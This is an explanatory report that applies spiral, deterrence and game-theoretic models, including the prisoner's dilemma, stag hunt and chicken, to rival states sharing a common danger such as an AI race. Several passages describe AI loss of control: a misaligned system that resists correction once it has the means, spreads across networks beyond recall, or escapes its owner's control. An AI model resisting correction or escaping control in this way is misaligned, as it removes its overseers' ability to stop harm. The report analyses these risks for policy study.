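# Spiral and deterrence dynamics when rival states share a common danger

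## What do the spiral and deterrence models say, and what is a common danger?

The spiral and deterrence models are two explanations in international relations of how rival states come into conflict. In the spiral model, both states want only security, but each one's defensive moves frighten the other, so threats make the conflict worse. The deterrence model attributes conflict to an expansionist rival that doubts the other side's resolve, so concessions make it worse. The political scientist Robert Jervis set out both models in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, building on work John Herz and Herbert Butterfield published in 1950 and 1951.

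Both models concern what two states may do to each other on purpose. Rivals can also face a common danger, a harm that both would suffer and want to avoid, such as an accidental nuclear launch, an epidemic or an AI system that its makers cannot control. Each government then has to decide whether the danger makes it safer to hold back or gives it a new reason to get ahead of its rival.

### Two models and their opposite advice

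The naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War fits either model. When Germany started to build a powerful navy, Britain objected that the ships could only be an offensive weapon aimed at Britain. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, recounted that the Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told King Edward VII that Germany could conquer Britain if it had a superior fleet, but that no naval victory could bring the British any nearer to Berlin.

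In the deterrence model, Germany is building up its navy because it wants more than it has and is testing whether anyone will stop it. Britain should then outbuild Germany and concede nothing, because a concession would teach Berlin that pressure works. In the spiral model, Germany builds ships out of fear, because the navy Britain already has could seize German colonies and trade in any quarrel. Each new British battleship deepens that fear, so Britain does better to show that it will not use its fleet for coercion. Jervis judged the British case half correct. The German navy was an instrument against Britain, but the British often overlooked how threatening their own navy was to Germany.

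MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. The "Deterrence Model"*, notes for a course on American foreign policy, describes two ways a government's policy can worsen the rival behaviour it was meant to improve. In the spiral model, the government punishes the rival, the rival hardens out of anger or fear, and the government concludes that the punishment was too mild and adds more. Two states with only minor differences can reach war this way. In the deterrence model, the government appeases the rival, which infers that its threats produced the concession and demands more. When the government finally draws a line, the rival does not believe it and crosses it. According to the notes, sometimes both policies would work and sometimes neither would. The choice between punishment and appeasement matters most when one would help and the other would do harm.

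Governments have trouble recognizing when they are in a spiral. They know that their own arms are defensive, assume that the rival knows it too, and so take any objection as a sign of bad intent. Jervis found a clear example in the 1949 Senate hearings on the treaty that created NATO. Secretary of State Dean Acheson testified that the treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression, and that any nation claiming to be its target should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." A Soviet government that was merely frightened could not object without seeming to confirm that it planned aggression.

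### The security dilemma and two kinds of rival

The spiral arises from the security dilemma, a situation in which steps one state takes to be safer make another less safe. For example, a navy large enough to protect a country's shipping also threatens every other state with a coast or colonies. *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (Jervis 2001) restates the root cause, which is that no authority stands above states to enforce their agreements. Even a government that is certain of its rival's good intentions today cannot be certain of them in ten years, nor can it guarantee its own. Ken Booth and Nicholas Wheeler, who interviewed Jervis in 2014, write in H-Diplo's *Tribute to the Life, Scholarship, and Legacy of Robert Jervis* (2022) that he treated the spiral model and the security dilemma as the same thing. It still helps to keep the terms apart, since two governments can be in a security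 dilemma, understand that they are, and avoid the spiral.

Which model applies depends on whether the rival is security-seeking or expansionist. A security-seeking state would rather keep what it has than accept the losses and risks of expanding. An expansionist state will accept heavy losses and real danger to get more, as Nazi Germany showed when it was prepared to risk its own survival. The two types differ in how much they will sacrifice and risk to expand, because, as Jervis observed, almost any state will improve its position at others' expense if it can do so with little loss or risk.

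A state's behaviour alone is seldom enough to tell which model fits, since the same hostile act can come from the hope of gain or the fear of loss. Jervis gives the example of the Soviet missiles in Cuba. Nikita Khrushchev seems to have wanted them partly to put pressure on the Western position in Berlin, which looks offensive. But his aims in Berlin included keeping West Germany without nuclear weapons and propping up the East German regime, which look defensive.

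Reassurance is action meant to persuade a rival that one does not intend to exploit its restraint. Words may help. When Khrushchev indicated that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba, he also stressed to President Kennedy that the Soviet Union knew it could not successfully attack the United States, and that Washington therefore had no reason to strike first. Other methods limit what either side could lose. Inspection gives warning of cheating, and Jervis added that two states can divide one large bargain into many small ones, so that a state that cheats gains little at any step and loses the benefits of the remaining bargains.

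All of this is dangerous if the rival is expansionist. British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as if his grievances were limited, partly because of what they believed about the origins of the First World War. The notes from MIT OpenCourseWare suggest asking whether the rival is an aggressor and knows it is one, whether its claims are legitimate, how strong it is, and whether what it demands would add to its power. The last question matters especially for technology, because a state that gives up a technical lead may be unable to recover it, and the rival may then take what was previously out of its reach.

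Critics of Jervis pointed out, and he accepted, that the division into two kinds of rival is too neat. Some states believe they can be secure only by expanding, and Jervis thought that trying to conciliate such a state would be as fruitless as appeasing an aggressor. A state can also want different things on different issues. Booth and Wheeler, in their essay for H-Diplo, describe the Cold War superpowers as security-seekers on nuclear weapons, where both at times recognised an interest in arms control, and as ideological enemies on nearly every other issue. This second possibility matters most when rivals share a common danger, because a government may covet its rival's allies and markets and still sincerely want to avoid an accident.

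### Three games

Game theory models these situations as games in which two states each choose between restraint and racing. Racing means developing a weapon or technology as fast as possible, with less care. Each state ranks the four possible outcomes from best (1) to worst (4), and the three standard games differ only in the ranking.

| Outcome for a state | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
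|---|---|---|---|
| It races, the rival is restrained | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Both are restrained | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Both race | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| It is restrained, the rival races | 4 | 4 | 3 |

In a prisoner's dilemma played once, racing is a state's best choice whatever its rival does. Both states therefore race and get their third-best outcome, although both prefer mutual restraint. If they expect to keep playing indefinitely, Jervis noted, racing is no longer the only rational choice, and each would give up the power to race if the other did too.

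The stag hunt takes its name from Rousseau's story of hunters who can eat well if they all keep their posts around a stag, but who lose it if one runs off after a rabbit. Every hunter prefers stag to rabbit, but one who doubts the others will go for the rabbit, because the worst result is to stay at one's post while someone else leaves. Two states in a stag hunt likewise do best by matching each other's choice to race or show restraint, so the outcome depends on trust. The spiral model describes, roughly, two such states that mistake each other for players of the prisoner's dilemma, who prefer racing alone to mutual restraint. Reassurance can get them out of the spiral, but it invites exploitation if the rival really does have that preference, unless something else holds that rival back.

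In chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers speed straight at each other, each side prefers to race if the other yields, but the worst outcome for both is that both race. The game has two stable outcomes, in each of which one side races and the other yields, and the players' preferences don't determine which side yields. Each player therefore gains by committing early and visibly to race. In a research agenda on conflict between advanced AI systems, the Effective Altruism Foundation illustrates this with a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window, and warns that AI systems or their overseers might rush to make similar commitments.

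The prisoner's dilemma turns into chicken with only one change, when mutual racing becomes each side's worst outcome. Jervis described this shift with the costs of war in mind, but a disaster that becomes more likely when both sides race could have the same effect. This would not necessarily calm them, since the side that seems more willing to risk disaster can extract concessions from the other.

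### Harms that neither side intends

In both models, the danger is a decision by the rival, and the remedy is to influence that decision. But a government can convince its rival that it is peaceful, or that it is resolute, and still have a faulty warning system. In his work on nuclear weapons, Jervis held that a crisis between nuclear powers could escape its managers' control through confusion and fear. As Robert Trager recounts in his essay for H-Diplo, Jervis saw some benefit in this risk because it made governments avoid crises. The risk of unintended harm can therefore restrain rivals, provided that they believe in it and that their own choices affect its likelihood. Common dangers differ a good deal in how much rivals' choices affect their likelihood.

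One example of a common danger is an accident with weapons that both sides hold, caused by one rival's false alarm, broken component or officer acting without orders. Rivalry makes such an accident more likely because forces on high alert have little time to discover a mistake. Preventing it may or may not strengthen the rival. A direct line between capitals, such as the 1963 hotline, adds almost nothing to either arsenal, but better-protected missiles add a good deal. Some American analysts argued around 1960 that both countries would gain if the Soviet Union hardened its missiles, because a state that can survive a surprise attack need not act on the first ambiguous warning. Jervis accepted this reasoning but noted that a less vulnerable rival is harder to coerce and may rely on its new protection while it does harm elsewhere.

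A third party that threatens both rivals is a different kind of danger, because it may well intend the harm even though neither rival does. Rivalry adds to this danger when one state arms or shields the third party to hurt the other. Measures against the third party can directly strengthen the rival, and may even be meant to. After Hitler came to power, Britain and France each felt safer when the other added to its forces. But they were hardly enemies, and two states that feared each other as much as they feared Germany would have had less reason to welcome the other's buildup. If the third party does not yet have the weapon, prevention consists largely of guarding materials and refusing to sell equipment, which strengthens the rival much less.

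A natural epidemic would occur even if the two states were on good terms, but their rivalry affects what happens afterwards. It can delay warnings, keep samples from being shared abroad and turn questions about the virus's origin into accusations. Vaccines and disease monitoring chiefly protect people, so a state that helps its rival with them gives up little military advantage, though the underlying science can also be used to cause harm. Trager describes a small American company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, that used AI to look for medicines while avoiding toxic molecules. When its researchers searched for toxic molecules instead, they found 40,000 potential toxins within six hours, including the nerve agent VX. Trager adds that DNA printing lets people produce and modify pathogens. A laboratory leak of an engineered pathogen is more like a weapons accident than a natural outbreak.

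When the common danger is a technology that may escape its builder's control, one of the rivals, or a company on its territory, creates the danger while seeking an advantage. Rivalry affects this kind of danger very directly, because care takes time and a racing state believes it has too little. Prevention is also most awkward for this kind of danger. The Effective Altruism Foundation cites the researcher Paul Christiano's definition of the AI alignment problem as the problem of building powerful AI systems "that are aligned with their ...". That definition doesn't require the operators to be friendly. A state that helped its rival solve the problem would reduce the risk of a shared disaster, but it might also give the rival a more dependable tool to use against it.

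Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot stop or reverse. This is narrower than misalignment, which Trager uses to cover even systems that may already have worsened political polarisation. Developers can correct a misaligned system if they can still switch it off, but misalignment is hard to detect, so they might discover it only after the system has the means to resist correction. It is uncertain how bad the result would be, and the Effective Altruism Foundation lists as an open question whether such a system would narrowly miss human values or depart from them altogether.

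A border would offer little protection in either case. As Trager notes, software is usually easy to copy and therefore easy to spread. A system with access to networks could run on, or act through, computers in many countries, and the government of the country where it started would have no special power to recall it. A state that had stopped its own development could still be harmed by a system its rival had lost control of, so its security would depend partly on how careful that rival was.

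## How does a common danger change what two rivals should do?

A state whose safety depends partly on its rival's care must still decide how careful to be itself. Restraint lowers the chance of disaster by an amount that depends on what the rival does, but it may also lose the state the race. A small example, with numbers invented for this report, shows how these considerations combine. It does not estimate the odds in any real race.

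### A worked example

Two states each choose once between racing and restraint, without knowing the other's choice. Winning the race is worth +10, losing it −10, and mutual restraint 0. If a disaster occurs, each state instead receives −D, and neither wins or loses the race. The probability of disaster is zero if both states hold back, 0.1 if one races, and r if both race. If there is no disaster, a state that races alone wins, and two states that both race are equally likely to win.

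These assumptions give four payoffs:

- A state that races alone wins with probability 0.9 and suffers disaster with probability 0.1, so it expects 9 − 0.1D.
- Its restrained rival expects −9 − 0.1D.
- If both race, the chances of winning and losing cancel out, and each expects −rD.
- If both hold back, each gets 0.

If its rival holds back, a state does better by racing only if 9 − 0.1D is greater than 0, so D must be below 90. If its rival races, the state gets −rD by racing and −9 − 0.1D by holding back, so it does better by racing only if (r − 0.1)D is below 9. The added risk, r − 0.1, is the extra probability of disaster that one side's racing causes when the other side is already racing.

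The two conditions together determine which game the states are in.

| r | Added risk | Prisoner's dilemma | Intermediate game | Restraint best whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | D below 45 | Chicken, D from 45 to 90 | D above 90 |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | D below 90 | Stag hunt, D from 90 to 180 | D above 180 |
| 0.1 | 0 | D below 90 | Stag hunt, D above 90 | Never |

When D is small, racing is the best choice in every row, and the danger only makes the result of the race worse. As D grows, the game becomes chicken if racing first stops being the better choice against a racing rival, and a stag hunt if it first stops being the better choice against a restrained rival.

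The payoffs in the cases below show how much the added risk matters. The first two cases have the same disaster cost, as do the last two.

| Outcome for a state | Prisoner's dilemma (D = 60, r = 0.15) | Chicken (D = 60, r = 0.3) | Stag hunt (D = 120, r = 0.15) | Restraint always best (D = 120, r = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It races, the rival is restrained | +3 | +3 | −3 | −3 |
| Both are restrained | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
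| Both race | −9 | −18 | −18 | −36 |
| It is restrained, the rival races | −15 | −15 | −21 | −21 |

At D = 60, a state whose rival is racing should race if r is 0.15 and hold back if r is 0.3. At D = 120 and r = 0.3, a state doesn't need to trust its rival, because it does better to hold back even if the rival races, although it still expects to lose 21. A government that knows only how bad the disaster would be therefore can't tell whether to join a race its rival has already begun.

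The boundary between chicken and the stag hunt is at r = 0.2, where the second racer adds exactly as much risk as the first. If two programmes caused accidents independently, each with probability 0.1, then r would be 0.19 and the stag hunt would cover only the range from D = 90 to D = 100. r could be well above that, since a state with a competitor close behind has a reason to skip tests. But it could also be as low as 0.1, if the danger came only from whichever system was finished first and a second racer changed who finished first without making that system more dangerous.

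In that last case, a state facing a racing rival does 9 better by racing, however large D is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result for a race to build artificial general intelligence, in which one player's waiting does not change the likelihood of catastrophe, so the size of the disaster does not affect the decision. By contrast, *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) treats a race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt, because the United States and China would each prefer that nobody built it. Both claims can be true at once in the example, because when r is 0.1 and D is above 90, both states prefer mutual restraint, but each should still race if it expects the other to.

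The first threshold also depends on the value of winning. It is D = 90, nine times that value, because a lone racer wins nine times for every disaster. If the lone racer's risk were 0.01 instead of 0.1, a disaster would have to be 99 times as bad as winning is good before racing against a restrained rival stopped being worthwhile. So two governments can agree that an accident would be terrible and still both want to race, if they think it unlikely enough.

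Jervis's general list of conditions that make cooperation more likely includes greater harm from mutual racing and less harm from being exploited. A common danger increases both harms, because a state that holds back alone also suffers if its rival's project goes wrong. When the rival is racing, the danger encourages restraint only to the extent that it increases the first harm more than the second. The added risk measures this difference.

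Jervis thought that fear of exploitation drives the security dilemma more than anything else. He illustrated this with the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme believed the United States had enough of a safety margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain. In the terms of the numerical example, the advocates put the cost of losing far above 10. A higher cost of losing makes restraint against a racing rival harder to justify, even if D and r stay the same.

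### How much trust restraint requires

Governments do not always consider mutual restraint. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compares the results if Britain builds alone, if Russia builds alone and if both build, and concludes in favour of building. It omits the case in which neither builds, and Jervis points out that this omission strongly biases the analysis.

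A government that does consider it, and finds itself in a stag hunt, has to estimate the probability p that its rival will hold back. Restraint then yields (1 − p)(−9 − 0.1D) on average, and racing yields p(9 − 0.1D) − (1 − p)rD. Within the stag hunt, restraint is the better choice if p is greater than

[9 − (r − 0.1)D] / [(0.2 − r)D].

The numerator is what a state loses by holding back when its rival races. The denominator is that loss plus what it loses by racing when its rival holds back. At D = 120 and r = 0.15, both losses are 3, so a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same.

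| Required probability that the rival holds back | D = 120 | D = 150 |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| r = 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.6 |

In both rows, restraint requires less trust when the disaster is worse, but the drop is much larger when the second racer adds risk. With r at 0.15, the loss from holding back alone shrinks as D grows and disappears at D = 180. With r at 0.1, that loss stays at 9 and only the loss from racing needlessly grows, so the required probability is 90/D, which falls towards zero but never reaches it.

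Chicken reverses the effect of trust. At D = 60 and r = 0.3, a state should race if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to hold back, and hold back if it thinks the chance is lower. A state that convinces its rival it will hold back therefore encourages the rival to race. The deterrence model's advice can apply here even to a rival with modest aims, because the chance to race safely and alone tempts it.

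### Kydd's account of trust and costly signals

In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd builds a theory of reassurance around trust and applies game theory to the Cold War. He argues that even states that strongly mistrust each other can reassure each other if they are in fact trustworthy. Kydd defines trust as the probability that the rival would rather reciprocate restraint than exploit it. This differs slightly from p, because a rival with that preference might still race out of fear.

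*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) models two rival states that each choose between restraint and racing in two rounds. A security-seeking state gets 2 from mutual restraint, 1 from racing against a restrained rival, 0 if both race and −1 if it holds back while its rival races. An expansionist state gets 1 from mutual restraint and 2 from racing against a restrained rival, and its other payoffs are the same. Each state knows its own type but not its rival's, and both see what happened in the first round before they choose in the second. The first round may have smaller or larger stakes.

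Suppose that each state thinks there is a one-third chance that its rival is security-seeking. If there were only one round, this would be too little trust for restraint, which requires a chance above one half. Now add a second round with equal stakes:

- A security-seeking state that opens with restraint expects 2/3. If its rival is also security-seeking, it gets 2 in each round. If the rival is expansionist, it loses 1 and then races for 0. Opening by racing would yield only 1/3, since it would lose the trust of a security-seeking rival.
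- An expansionist state expects 2/3 if it races immediately. It expects 1/3 if it imitates restraint in the first round in order to exploit its rival in the second, because its rival will probably race in the first round and make the imitation expensive.

Restraint in the first round is therefore a costly signal, meaning that an expansionist state would lose too much by imitating it. At this level of trust, the signal works as long as the first-round stakes are between two-thirds and twice the second-round stakes. If they were smaller, an expansionist state would gain by pretending to be peaceful. If they were larger, the first step would be too risky for a security-seeking state.

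*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) states the underlying condition that trustworthy players must be more willing than untrustworthy, expansionist ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Both types lose equally when a rival exploits them, but only the expansionist type gives up a gain by not exploiting its rival. So a suitable level of stakes exists however little the two sides trust each other, although the range of suitable levels narrows as trust falls.

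This is a reply to offensive realists, who hold that states can almost never be confident of each other's intentions and must prepare for the worst. They argue that a gesture safe enough for a frightened state to risk is also easy enough for a hostile one to fake. Kydd answers that a series of steps can begin small and grow. His book applies this to the late 1980s, when Mikhail Gorbachev took dramatic and often unilateral steps to disengage the Soviet Union from Europe and eventually reassured even very suspicious observers. But Kydd does not think mistrust is usually a mistake, and he judges that suspicion during the Cold War was mostly well founded because the Soviet Union could not be trusted.

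Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 participants, almost all undergraduates, who played for money at Purdue University. Middling stakes worked best, as Kydd predicted, and players correctly treated restraint as stronger evidence of good intentions when it cost more. But even in the most favourable case, with high initial trust and equal stakes in the two rounds, two security-seeking players both cooperated in the second round only 54 per cent of the time. When initial trust was low, such pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time even at middling stakes. Experienced officials may do better than students, but the results give little reason to expect a well-chosen gesture alone to secure cooperation.

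Kydd's model does not include a common danger, but the worked example suggests how one would affect it. A greedier state that values winning at 20 instead of 10 does better by racing against a restrained rival until D reaches 180. If D is 120 and r is 0.15, this state still has prisoner's dilemma preferences, while the ordinary state prefers mutual restraint. A rival's restraint is then some evidence of which kind of state it is.

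If D is 200, both kinds of state prefer mutual restraint, so a state can more safely hold back without knowing which kind its rival is. But the rival's restraint is also weaker evidence of which kind it is, because even a greedy state would hold back to avoid the disaster. A government that sees its rival handle a dangerous technology carefully may reasonably expect it to keep being careful, but has learned little about whether the rival would pass up a safer chance to expand.

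### What the example leaves out

Suppose that the two states in the example are not equally strong, and that one would win four races out of five, with D at 120 and r at 0.15. The weaker state expects −23.1 if both race and −21 if it holds back alone, so it should hold back whatever the stronger state does. The stronger state, if it understands this, should hold back too, because racing alone would yield −3. Inequality therefore leads to mutual restraint here, but only because both states consider the disaster equally bad. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models states with unequal capabilities, the leading state may pause for fear of catastrophe while a laggard that worries less about losing control races to overtake it.

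The example also assumes that each state chooses only once. When rivals choose repeatedly, restraint can be rational even in a prisoner's dilemma, but only if a state whose rival races now can still race later. A decisive victory or a disaster could make that impossible, so the threat of later racing works best when technology advances in small steps that leave neither side beaten.

Both states also choose without seeing what the other does. Jervis observed that a state able to survive being cheated can wait to see its rival's choice before making its own. In the stag hunt, this visibility removes most of the difficulty, because the first state holds back knowing that the second will match it. Visibility helps less in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where the second state races anyway, and in chicken it favors whichever state visibly races first. Where states can hide their progress, a promise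 of restraint is worth less even in the stag hunt. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain between two competing firms, because a cheater can build a bigger lead the longer its new capabilities stay hidden.

Finally, the example assumes that both states know D and that each knows the other knows it. Suppose instead that one government puts D at 120 but thinks its rival puts it at 60, with r at 0.15. It would prefer mutual restraint, but it expects the rival to race whatever happens, so it should race too. The rival may be just as worried and making the same mistake. Sharing scientific evidence might correct the mistake, but Kydd (2010), in *Learning together, growing apart*, a study of global warming, warns that it can deepen distrust when a state sees how its rival reacts to information the state itself finds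 credible.

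## When does shared disaster risk restrain a technology race?

The two-state example took the value of winning and the probability of disaster as given. Several recent models of a race to build advanced AI include factors that determine those numbers, such as how much ground a racing state gains on its rival and how fast safety research advances. Some restraint is possible in all of these models, but how much depends heavily on their assumptions about the race.

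### The gain from finishing first

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) for the research organisation RAND, models two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses once between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that takes resources away from reducing risk. The country that builds AGI first receives a benefit, A, and the other receives a smaller benefit, B, from adopting the technology later. If either country accelerates, both lose an amount, c, which covers harm from misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.

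Countries that choose the same pace are equally likely to finish first. If only one accelerates, the other still finishes first with probability x, which is below one half. The expected payoffs are:

- If both keep to the baseline, each expects 0.5A + 0.5B.
- If both accelerate, each expects 0.5A + 0.5B − c.
- A country that accelerates alone expects (1 − x)A + xB − c, and its rival expects xA + (1 − x)B − c.

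A country that accelerates against a baseline rival therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If the gain is larger than the loss, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the loss is larger, it becomes a coordination game, here with the same structure as a stag hunt. Suppose that A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, so that the gain is 2. With c at 1, a country expects 7 from accelerating alone and 6 from mutual restraint, so it accelerates. With c at 3, it expects only 5 from accelerating alone, so mutual restraint becomes stable.

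A country gains 2 by accelerating when its rival is already doing so, however large c is, as in the two-state example when the added risk was zero. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* makes a similar assumption about the race as a whole, which is why it reaches the opposite conclusion about restraint. In the RAND model, a large c helps by reducing the trust that restraint requires. Under these payoffs, a country should keep to the baseline if the probability that its rival will do so is above the gain divided by c, which is two-thirds when c is 3 and one quarter when c is 8.

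Abraham and colleagues consider the game of chicken an unrealistic model of the race. In their model, chicken would arise only if accelerating reduced a country's chance of finishing first or benefited the world. But this result depends on their assumption that one accelerating country creates all the danger. They acknowledge that a second accelerating country might add to the danger and change the game, which is how chicken arises in the two-state example.

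### Interim gains and timelines

In the repeated version of the model, the countries choose a pace in every round, and AGI arrives in each round with a fixed probability q. Until it arrives, they earn interim returns from less advanced AI, which depend on the pace each has chosen. If each country picks one pace and keeps to it, mutual restraint is stable when

[q/(1 − q)] × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < R − F,

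where R is a country's interim return per round when both keep to the baseline, and F is its return when it accelerates alone. With the gain from accelerating at 2 and c at 1, the second bracket equals 1. If q is 0.1, restraint has to earn a country 0.11 more per round than accelerating would. If q is 0.5, it has to earn 1 more.

Abraham and colleagues conclude from this condition that cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, but this holds only if the baseline pace is also more profitable until AGI arrives. A country that accelerates might instead win customers and military contracts along the way, and a longer wait would then make restraint harder by giving it more time to collect them. For example, if c is 3 and accelerating alone earns 0.5 more per round, mutual restraint is stable only when AGI has more than a one-in-three chance of arriving in each round.

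Punishment can solve this problem. Suppose both countries keep to the baseline until one of them accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently. Each country earns 1 per round when both hold back, 2 when it accelerates alone and 0.5 when both accelerate, with c back at 1. Restraint is then stable if q is 0.1, even though accelerating alone earns the most in the short run and is the better bet if AGI arrives. Restraint fails if q is 0.5, because too few rounds are likely to remain for the punishment to deter. The threat also works only if each country can detect that the other has accelerated.

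### When a larger prize brings a larger danger

In the RAND model, the prize and the danger are independent, so a government can expect an enormous advantage from AGI and still think the risk is small. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that this combination is hard to defend. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman start from the same assumptions and conclude that a race would be extremely dangerous.

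The advantage would be decisive only if capabilities jumped very quickly, because a rival could keep up with gradual progress or intervene. But control is also most difficult during a rapid jump, because methods that worked on weaker systems may fail and there is little time to invent new ones. A system strong enough to defeat a great power's armed forces would also threaten its owner if it escaped control. Katzke and Futerman add that a rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack the project before it was finished, and that even a controlled superintelligence could give a few people enough power to overthrow a democratic government.

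In the RAND model, these arguments mean that c rises with A − B. Since the gain from accelerating never exceeds half of A − B, an expected cost above half the prize is enough to make mutual restraint stable. Katzke and Futerman illustrate the resulting trust dilemma with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. (Their printed table reverses the 2 and the 0, which would make restraint best whatever the rival did and contradict their text.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. This threshold is low because they set the value of mutual restraint so high, and they don't base that value on any measurement.

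Another of their examples shows how a state that cares only about survival could still choose to build superintelligence. In it, the United States believes it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling the system. It also believes there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction. It therefore accepts a 10 per cent risk of disaster to avoid a 20 per cent risk. On these numbers, an agreement with China could change the decision by reducing the chance that China builds one to below 10 per cent. Katzke and Futerman make the same point about inspection, which only needs to make cheating unlikely enough.

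Only one of the dangers they describe, loss of control, is a common danger. A preventive attack is a deliberate act, and the fear of one restrains a state as ordinary deterrence does. That fear could also make the race worse. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, models the United States and China in a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth but both sides choose sabotage. Adding the possibility of preemptive strikes strengthens the incentive to compete. Repeating the game also makes competition worse, whereas in the model by Abraham and colleagues repetition can help. Root finds possible conditions for cooperation only after including risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology.

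### Why a laggard may race while the leader pauses

These models mostly treat the rivals as equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Edward Roussel and colleagues, gives one rival a lead. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which in October 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe.

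Each state in the model either races or pauses, and four quantities affect its choice:

- The capability gap is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth. A larger gap makes the leader more likely to win if both states make the same choice.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A state that wins safely gets 1, and one that loses safely gets 1 − W.
- The cost of uncontrolled AI, C, falls on both states. A cost of 1 is as large as the benefit of a safe win.
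- Technological uncertainty makes the winner harder to predict and reduces what a state gains by racing. The paper describes it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, although in the equations one state always wins.

The winner has a 15 per cent chance of losing control if it raced and no chance if it paused. The word "pause" is a little misleading, because one state still wins when both pause. Pausing in the model is closer to careful development than to a moratorium.

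A state will pause opposite a pausing rival if

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − P/P′) − 1,

where P is its chance of winning if both pause and P′ is its chance if it races alone. Suppose two equal states compete for a prize that goes entirely to the winner, so that W is 1, and take the higher of the two levels of uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues plot. Racing alone raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 68 per cent. It then prefers to race if C is below about 0.76, even if its rival pauses. Above about 2.16, it pauses even if its rival races. Between those values the states are in a stag hunt. If W falls to 0.7, the lower threshold drops to 0.23.

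Now give one state enough of a lead to win 73 per cent of the time when both make the same choice. The thresholds move apart:

| State | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | At any C | C above 0.70 |
| Laggard | C above 1.57 | C above 3.63 |

If C is 1, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard races. Both consider losing control equally bad, but the laggard would have only a 27 per cent chance of winning if it paused as well. Racing raises that chance to 44 per cent and, after allowing for the risk of disaster, raises its expected value from 0.27 to 0.31. The leader still has a 56 per cent chance of winning and would gain too little from racing to justify the extra danger.

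Roussel and colleagues call this outcome Subversion. Their other three outcomes are Safe Harmony, in which both states pause; Preemption, in which both race; and Trust, in which either result is stable. In the two-state example, unequal strength led both sides to hold back, because neither side won if both did. Here a mutual pause probably lets the leader win, so a laggard could reasonably object to agreeing to one even if it fully accepted the danger.

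The model's 15 per cent risk is based on surveys of AI researchers. The median estimate for human extinction in such surveys is usually about 5 per cent. An earlier survey found a 31 per cent chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes, and in a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a one-in-ten chance of a catastrophe. These answers concern advanced AI in general, but in the model all of the risk comes from racing, so it probably overstates how much danger a pause would remove.

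Lowering the risk from 15 to 5 per cent raises the equal states' lower threshold only from 0.76 to 1.21, because the same number also sets how much speed a state gains by racing. A smaller risk therefore brings a smaller advantage. If the two are separated, the threshold rises much more. If racing still raised the chance of winning to 68 per cent but carried only a 5 per cent risk, C would have to reach 4.3 before mutual pausing was stable. At a 1 per cent risk, it would have to reach about 25. A lower risk raised the threshold in the two-state example in much the same way.

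### Keeping pace with safety research

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let competitors change their speed at any time. The competitors are two profit-maximising firms, although a footnote suggests that the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm develops at a speed between 0, a complete pause, and 1, racing. Safety research raises a capability threshold at a fixed speed g, which is slower than racing. There is no danger while both firms' capabilities are at or below the threshold.

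Once the more capable firm passes the threshold, both firms face a hazard, the rate at which a disaster may strike, which may increase as capability moves further past the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm that has passed the threshold cannot remove the danger by pausing, because its existing systems remain hazardous until safety research catches up. "Pacing" means advancing along the threshold at speed g.

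A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate β. To compare joint pacing with joint racing, suppose the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ and the firms discount future profits at rate ρ. Both firms start at the threshold and earn 1 a year each.

- If both pace, profits grow at g(α − β), and their present value is 1/[ρ − g(α − β)].
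- If both race, profits grow at α − β until a disaster ends them, and their present value is 1/[ρ + λ − (α − β)].

Pacing is worth at least as much when its denominator is no larger, which means that

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the growth both firms give up by pacing. If α is 0.3, β is 0.2, g is 0.5 and ρ is 0.15, joint pacing is the better outcome when the hazard is at least 0.05, or roughly a 5 per cent chance of disaster each year.

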